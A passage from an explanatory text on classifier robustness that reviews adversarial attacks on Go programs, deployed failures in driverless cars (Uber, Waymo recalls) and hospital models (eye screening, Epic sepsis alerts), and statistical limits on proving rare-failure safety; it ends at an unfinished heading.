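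The computing needed to find a new attack is a better guide to whether stronger systems have fewer blind spots than the number of attacks found. If stronger systems were running out of blind spots, attackers should need a growing share of the computing that went into the system. In Go the share was 14% for the original ring attack and 26% for the adversary at the end of the nine rounds, but only 8% for one against KataGo's official defence. These figures can't establish a trend, because they come from different search settings and win rates, and some attackers started from an earlier adversary. Still, each attack took much less computing than building the program. Tseng and colleagues note that defending against one *fixed* attack also takes little computing, and think that training against a large enough collection might eventually work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took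 18 times as much computing as the defence in their arms race.

None of the Go experiments varied only the size of the network. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues came closer in a 2024 study of language models with millions to billions of weights. Without training on attacks, larger models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but not reliably. They also gained more from such training. For every model studied, extra computing helped the attacker more than the defender, though the trends suggest that defenders could gain the advantage at sizes well beyond those tested.

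## Failures in road vehicles and hospitals

A classifier used in a car or hospital is one part of a larger system. Other software tracks objects, predicts their movements and chooses an action, and people are supposed to catch mistakes. The system can fail even when the classifier is right. Accident reports, recall filings and outside evaluations help locate the part that failed, although companies wrote some of these documents about their own products.

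### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

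The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It was then about 110 metres from her, roughly four times its stopping distance under hard braking. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle and back. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path afresh. It predicted that a bicycle or a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay still, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

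The self-driving Uber SUV's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. According to the board's findings, quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the unstable classifier was only part of the problem. Software that kept her earlier positions could have detected that something was crossing the road without identifying it.

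The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. The car could no longer avoid a collision, but it could still slow down. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit set in Uber's design, would in the ideal case have cut the speed at impact to about 15 mph. However, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

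The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last safeguard. According to The Nation (Thailand), the board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip". Tempe police had found that she was watching a television programme. The board also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators.

Uber later removed the delay, left the Volvo's own automatic braking on and put two people in each test car. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its revised software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have braked in time. The replay tested the revised software only on the crash that had prompted the changes. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

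### Five Waymo recalls in twelve months

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In a software recall, Waymo updates the software on the cars, which it owns, or restricts where they drive, so nobody has to take them to a garage. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the causes in them are Waymo's own findings.

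| Recall | Vehicles | What the car met | What the car did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | A stopped school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Updated the software by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A flooded lane on a faster road | Detected the water, slowed and kept going | Kept cars away from places and times with a high flood risk |
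| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway lanes closed for construction | Drove in, sometimes at speed | Updated the software by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 (press figure) | A closed freeway lane | Entered it and kept driving | Stopped freeway driving while it works on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 (press figure) | An officer directing traffic by hand | Stopped, then moved off after losing sight of the officer | Updated the software by 6 November 2026 |

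The figure for the two November recalls comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A press report listed in The Machine Record, an online register of such cases, gives 3,871 instead. That is the number in the June recall, so the outlet may have confused the two figures.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect: on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water. Because the error was in the car's response, even a perfect flood classifier would not have prevented it.

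The recall covers driving software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for years. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted its operations through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. In May it was still developing a permanent fix.

#### Freeway construction zones

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first cause is a failure of perception and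 the second a failure of planning, but Waymo does not say how many cars each affected.

The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. In the same period, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the new recall covers an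 issue similar to the one in June.

The June update did not solve the general problem of closed lanes. The press accounts don't give the cause of the autumn incidents, so the update may still have fixed the particular faults Waymo had found. The accounts also omit the number of freeway miles driven, so the counts of six, seven and eleven are not enough to tell whether the problem became more or less frequent.

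#### An officer out of sight

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view. A crash report filed with NHTSA, probably about the same event, describes an 8 mph collision in Austin that month, with damage but no reported injuries.

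The car had recognized the signal, at least well enough to stop, but it no longer treated the order as in force once the person who gave it was out of view. Uber's software had made a related error when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. A test that scores one image at a time would miss both faults, because each concerns what the system retains from one moment to the next.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

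US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until its lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds back. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving round a stopped bus. According to a later letter from NHTSA to the company, the car came from a side street on the bus's right, passed close to children getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and went past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said at the time that the lights and stop arm were not visible from the car's angle of approach.

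NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be "high". The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 such incidents. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

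#### The fault Waymo found

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release in wide use from mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

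The car had therefore already responded to the bus. The error came from combining a new prediction method with an old rule that had caused no known trouble. A developer who tested either part alone might have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October after noticing that cases were becoming more common. The company installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It counted 12 police citations for the fault and no collisions.

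#### Incidents after the fix

In Austin, the cars continued to pass school buses after the recall, a district spokesperson said, and the total number of violations had reached 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. The new release could not have caused any that occurred before mid-September.

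One of the Austin incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the morning of 12 January. A Waymo approaching a stopped bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

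A human assistant made the immediate error that morning by giving the software a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant did so or why the software needed to ask. The November fix changed how a car balances stopping against getting out of the way, so it could not have prevented this error.

#### The federal query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, notes that the query is not a finding against Waymo and that NHTSA has not published the total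 number of incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not end the behaviour, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share is 60%, the weekly rate fell by about 60%.

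That estimate depends on when NHTSA stopped counting. The incidents come from its earlier investigation, and if the count covers only 15 school weeks after the fix, a share of 60% would mean the rate fell by 10%. A fair comparison also requires the number of school buses the cars met in each period, because the fleet grew. Reporting may have changed too, because districts and police were watching for Waymos by the winter.

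Waymo's statement about citations is encouraging but incomplete, because a citation requires somebody to report the violation and the police to act on it. Waymo's first known case did not lead to one. Outsiders could judge the repair much better if the company published, each month, the number of buses its vehicles illegally passed per thousand encounters.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. The company's figures at the end of 2025, cited in NPR's report on the school-bus recall, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By autumn 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

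Most of the outside support is not fully independent. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than would be expected from human drivers. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, written with Waymo staff, found two injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on Waymo's judgement of what counts as a crash. NPR also cites supporting analyses from Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, but these are hardly separate checks, since the newsletter's founder used to report for Ars Technica, which has republished some of his newsletter articles.

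The good crash record and the recalls are compatible. A crash rate is an average, like a held-out score, and the school-bus incidents did not affect it because no car hit anyone. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. Even at 2,000 a week, they would have had about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, so the cited violations would be less than 0.1% of them. Passing a school bus is still a serious error, because the bus may hide a child in front of it. The peer-reviewed comparison covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway construction zones.

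Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do so before it decided on the recall. Unlike one driver's bad habit, though, a fault in a software release affects every car that runs it, from the day it is installed.

Some incidents are harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously outside a school at that time of day.

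### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Medical systems can fail in use without giving a wrong diagnosis. Google developed a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs about as well as specialists. In Thailand, nurses at local clinics took such photographs and sent them to an eye specialist, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result that the classifier could provide in minutes.

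For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed screening and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. To guard against wrong answers, the system was designed to reject any photograph below a set quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and bright surroundings produced poorer photographs. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought they could read themselves.

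When an image was rejected, the study's rules required a referral to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work and making a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections added delays because each image had to be uploaded before the system could grade it.

The classifier's quality threshold did not suit the conditions in the clinics, a weakness that a test on good photographs could not reveal. There is no record of the classifier misreading the images it accepted. The team later changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

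A larger trial suggests that the system could work well in such clinics. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

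### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their records every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although few independent results were available. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

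In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with actual cases of sepsis across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

| At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range | Result |
|---|---|
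| Sepsis cases that set off an alert | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 of 2,552 (67%) |
| Hospital stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model correctly flagged 843 cases of sepsis, but staff were already treating 660 of them in time. In the other 183, clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly.

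The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes partly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers relied partly on billing records, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. That may be true, but many hospitals had no comparable results from which to judge how much adjustment the model needed.

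The model also used some of the doctors' actions, such as orders for antibiotics, as inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well but comes too late to be useful, as a chest drain did for the collapsed-lung classifier. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and fell to about chance when they also excluded predictions made after treatment had begun.

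Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan figures therefore apply to an old version, but they are still good evidence that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a tool before anyone outside the company publishes a careful test of it.

### Mortality models that ignore a dying patient

Hospitals also use, or plan to use, models that estimate a patient's risk of death, so that staff can attend first to those who are getting worse. Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, published in *Communications Medicine*. They invented patients whose condition was plainly dangerous and checked whether the predicted risk went up, instead of scoring the models on held-out patients.

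The researchers worked with doctors to decide which values should cause alarm. In some test cases they moved vital signs far outside the normal range, and in others they made a patient deteriorate steadily over several hours. They also generated cases with gradient ascent, a guided search also used in image attacks. The experiments covered several types of model and four datasets, two of them for the related task of predicting whether patients with breast or lung cancer would survive five years.

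The models that predicted death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the serious conditions in the made-up cases. Some did not assign a high enough risk to any of these conditions. The cancer models had similar weaknesses.

The likely cause is a gap in the data. Hospital staff treat patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, so the records contain few patients with untreated extreme values, and most patients survive. A model can therefore achieve a good average score without learning how risk rises at the extremes, which doctors know from physiology.

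The 66% is not an error rate for real patients, because changing one vital sign and leaving the rest normal may create a combination that no living patient would have. A model's low risk score for such a combination is harder to call wrong. The models were also research versions, not products in use. But steady deterioration is common in intensive care, and a model meant to warn of it should respond. The method is cheap enough for any hospital to try before installing such a model.

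### How these failures differ from laboratory attacks

Nobody tried to fool any of these systems. The cars encountered a school bus, a flood, traffic cones and a police officer, and the clinics used ordinary rooms with the lights on. Such situations make up a small share of all driving or all training images, but a fleet that covers two million miles a week encounters rare situations regularly. A large enough fleet will therefore come across a weakness in normal use, without an attacker searching for one.

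Defences against adversarial examples would have helped little in these cases, because tiny changes to an image did not cause the failures. The car in the flood had already detected the water, and the car in the school-bus failure had already slowed or stopped. Herzberg's case most resembles a laboratory attack, because the software kept changing its label for her. But those changes occurred over several seconds in an ordinary scene, and the software contributed much to the failure by discarding her earlier positions. Stress tests of a whole system over time would be more relevant to these cases than attacks on single images.

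In several of the cases, a person was supposed to be the last safeguard, but that safeguard often failed. Uber's operator was not watching, Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and staff using Epic's model received seven false alarms for every true one. Laboratory studies seldom include such people, although they affect how much harm a wrong answer does.

Waymo's construction-zone update resembles the repairs to KataGo. It addressed the faults the company had identified, but within months the cars were entering closed lanes again. The comparison is limited because the causes of the later incidents are mostly unpublished. Unlike a Go program, Waymo can also stop driving in conditions its cars handle badly, as it did with flood-prone roads and then with freeways. This protects people before anyone understands the fault.

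Some failures are better documented than others. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could count violations that hurt nobody. Most other near misses leave no such evidence outside the company involved, and in hospitals a missed warning can be hard to identify because sick patients get worse for many other reasons.

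## How much testing a claim of safety needs

If a hospital has used a classifier on 1,000 patients without a serious error, or a company's cars have driven a million miles without killing anyone, that is some evidence that the system is safe. More trials make the evidence stronger, but ruling out rare failures takes far more trials than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

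(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the bound is about 0.3%. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would have at most a 5% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 patients. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

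Any failure during the test raises the bound, to about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, a team needs 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

The usual target for the most critical aircraft software is one failure in a billion hours. To show that software meets this target, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

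### Why repairs and backups do not shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued that measuring the reliability of life-critical software by testing is infeasible. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

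One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Each remaining fault is rarer than the one before, so the last few take nearly all the testing time.

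Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem. Separately trained classifiers raise the same difficulty, since a second network also misclassified the photographs in ImageNet-A that the first had misclassified.

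The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could be tested to the same standard in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A medical classifier is closer to this case than flight software is, but someone has to determine the correct answer for every test image. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically for most critical software is "relatively modest".

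### How many miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, gives the corresponding calculation for cars. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a fleet would need, all at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
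|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the test produces no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and proving that a fleet causes 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion.

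In Kalra and Paddock's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025, those distances would take about two and a half years and about a century. But Waymo drives those miles with the public on board, after deciding to release the cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before that decision. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure in a few years, which is why the published comparisons with human drivers rely on them rather than on deaths.

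### When earlier tests stop counting

These calculations assume that each condition is as common in testing as it will be in use. Suppose a fleet completes three million trips without a failure, 300 of them (0.01%) on icy roads. The rule of three puts the overall failure rate below one in a million, but the same rule allows a failure rate on ice as high as 1%. If the company expands to a city where 5% of trips are on ice, the overall rate there could be 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original bound.

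The trials must also be independent. A camera that films a school bus for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 images, but a classifier that misses the bus in one frame will probably miss it in many others. Counting frames as separate trials makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. When engineers repair a program, the result is a new program, and the old one's clean record does not automatically carry over. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) listed this among the limits of the RAND calculation. He wrote that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came with a new release, so no number of miles on the previous release could have revealed it.

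Most of a car's behaviour survives a software update, so discarding all earlier mileage after each update would be too strict. It would also make mileage nearly useless as evidence. If a fleet that drives two million miles a week received new software every week, each week's driving could show only that the current version causes fewer than 150 deaths per 100 million miles, about 140 times the human rate. But mileage alone doesn't show how much behaviour survives an update. The 2020 underspecification study gives a reason for caution with retrained networks, since changing only the random seed changed how networks behaved on unusual inputs.

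### Classifier errors against industrial limits

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared classifiers with the safety integrity levels used in industry. A standard assigns a function an integrity level according to the harm its failure could do, and a higher level requires a lower failure rate. Lohn reads the levels as plain failure rates to show the scale of the problem, but admits that this oversimplifies them and that some standards don't allow any such number for software.

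| Standard | Loosest numerical limit | Strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation software | One failure in 1,000 hours | One in a billion hours |
| Cars | One in a million hours | One in 100 million hours |
| General industry (IEC 61508), continuous use | One in 100,000 hours | One in 100 million hours |
| General industry (IEC 61508), occasional use | One in 10 uses | One in 10,000 uses |

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 ranked the right answer first between 85% and 90% of the time. They were therefore wrong more than once in ten uses, which is too often for even the loosest limit in the table. When a classifier was allowed five guesses, the error rate fell to a few per cent, which meets the limit for the lowest grade only.

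Continuous use requires much higher accuracy. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours. Classifiers have improved since 2020, but one with 99.9% accuracy would still make 36 errors an hour at that speed.

This comparison holds classifiers to too strict a standard, because one wrong frame seldom causes an accident and the limits apply to a whole function, such as emergency braking, rather than to each component. Lohn points out that engineers can reach a strict safety level with weaker parts by adding backups, giving a person time to intervene, or restricting where the system operates. Backups help only if they fail at different times, which Butler and Finelli found hard to prove.

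#### Gradual decline outside the training distribution

Engineers often call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break down just beyond them. Lohn tested this on five networks of the time, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, without retraining them. He altered 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten levels of severity. The changes were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch covering part of the picture, and many small patches.

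Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though Lohn concedes that some of the curves drop more suddenly. With Gaussian blur, it declined in a nearly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. The networks had different weaknesses. The VGG networks were fairly accurate under changes in brightness, while Inception-v3 did badly on those but was comparatively stable under noise.

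He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3–13% of words wrong when people read text aloud, 8–23% with various accents, and 22–43% in noisy recordings. People transcribing the same recordings also did worse with accents and noise, though usually by less.

A smooth average can hide sudden failures. If the network abruptly stops recognising the object at a different level of blur in each photograph, the average over 1,000 photographs will still decline smoothly. A driver, however, needs the network to recognise the particular pedestrian ahead. The curves also describe only the changes Lohn chose, so an engineer can use them to estimate how a network will perform in slightly thicker fog, but not whether it will recognise an overturned bus.

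Lohn suggests grading conditions by their distance from the training distribution and setting a permitted failure rate for each grade. The overall failure rate is found by multiplying each grade's failure rate by how often that grade occurs, then adding the results. Suppose 95% of inputs are familiar and have a failure rate of 0.1%, 4.9% are slightly unusual with a failure rate of 1%, and 0.1% are very unusual with a failure rate of 30%. The overall rate is 0.174%, and the very unusual inputs cause about a sixth of the failures despite being only a thousandth of the inputs. The method requires a good estimate of how often very unusual inputs occur, which is difficult because the test data contain so few of them.

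### Attack error as an upper limit

A survey of attacks and defences for safety-critical image classifiers proposes a test that needs fewer images. It assumes that a classifier's true error rate lies between its error on ordinary test images and its error under the worst attack. If the error under attack met the safety limit, nobody would need millions of test images. The researchers tried many combinations of attack and defence on two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, using 100 images per attack. Every combination missed the safety limits by several orders of magnitude.

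The figures are failures per second of computing time, which makes them hard to interpret. The same network gets a worse score on a faster computer because it makes its mistakes sooner, a problem acknowledged in the survey. Some defences improved the score mainly by slowing the network down.

The bound holds for a fixed set of disturbances, such as all changes of up to one brightness step per pixel. The chance that a *random* disturbance from the set causes an error can't exceed the share of images for which *some* disturbance in the set does, but it can be far lower. In the 2013 experiments on MNIST, random noise did far less damage than much smaller deliberate changes. Dust and rain aren't designed to cause errors, so without an attacker the bound is usually far too pessimistic. A hospital that applied it would probably have to reject every available image classifier, including the eye-screening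 system that did well in the Thai trial.

The bound can also be too low because, like a certificate, it covers only small changes to the test images. A network could resist every small attack and still fail on most images of a bus lying on its side. Attack error is the right measure where somebody may attack, and it's useful for comparing how sensitive two networks are to small disturbances. But it does not give a trustworthy upper limit on failures in ordinary use.

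### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A company's incident records can reveal something about the failures missing from them. Suppose that engineers have sorted 1,000 incidents by kind, and that 120 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind at

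(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of incidents) = 120/1,000 = 12%.

Of the 1,000 incidents, 120 are the only one of their kind. Each of these would have looked new to anyone who had seen only the other 999. An incident picked at random therefore has a 12% chance of being unlike all the others, and the next incident should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate is easy to compute, but it assumes that future incidents will come from the same conditions as past ones, so it fails when a fleet moves to a new city. It also depends on how finely engineers sort the incidents. If they treat all illegal passes of school buses as one kind, fewer kinds will appear only once than if they separate buses seen from the front, the side and behind. The estimate does not measure how serious the new kinds will be.

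#### Heavy tails

The same quantity shows how much a company can gain by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. In each of two imaginary cities, a car starts with ten failures per million miles. In the first city, ten kinds of situation cause the failures, and each kind occurs once per million miles. In the second, 100,000 kinds cause them, and each occurs once per ten billion miles.

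| | Ten kinds of failure | 100,000 kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Good–Turing estimate that the next is new | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |
| Failures left per million miles after fixing every kind found | Almost none | 9.99 |

Both test drives produce the same number of incidents, and the repairs are equally good, but in the second city they remove only a thousandth of the risk. The table assumes, unrealistically, that driving continues on the original software for the full ten million miles. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events of this sort together make up a large part of the total.

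Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the surprises on real roads have a heavy tail, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety. His newer essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares training data to records of a million lottery tickets, which probably wouldn't include a million-dollar prize.

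Many of these surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs all appear in ordinary training data, but there are practically unlimited ways to combine them. Koopman adds that retraining does not always fix a known problem. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He expects it will take at least a decade for cars to handle enough rare cases without remote human help.

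However, a heavy tail of situations need not produce a heavy tail of failures. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car has probably never encountered a man in a giraffe costume crossing the road, but it only has to detect an obstacle and stop. Koopman defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data and counts almost every mistake as one, so his definition can't be used to determine how many rare situations a car would handle correctly. Incident records could help. If companies published the share of their incidents that were the only one of their kind, outsiders could check whether it fell as the fleets drove more.

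### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

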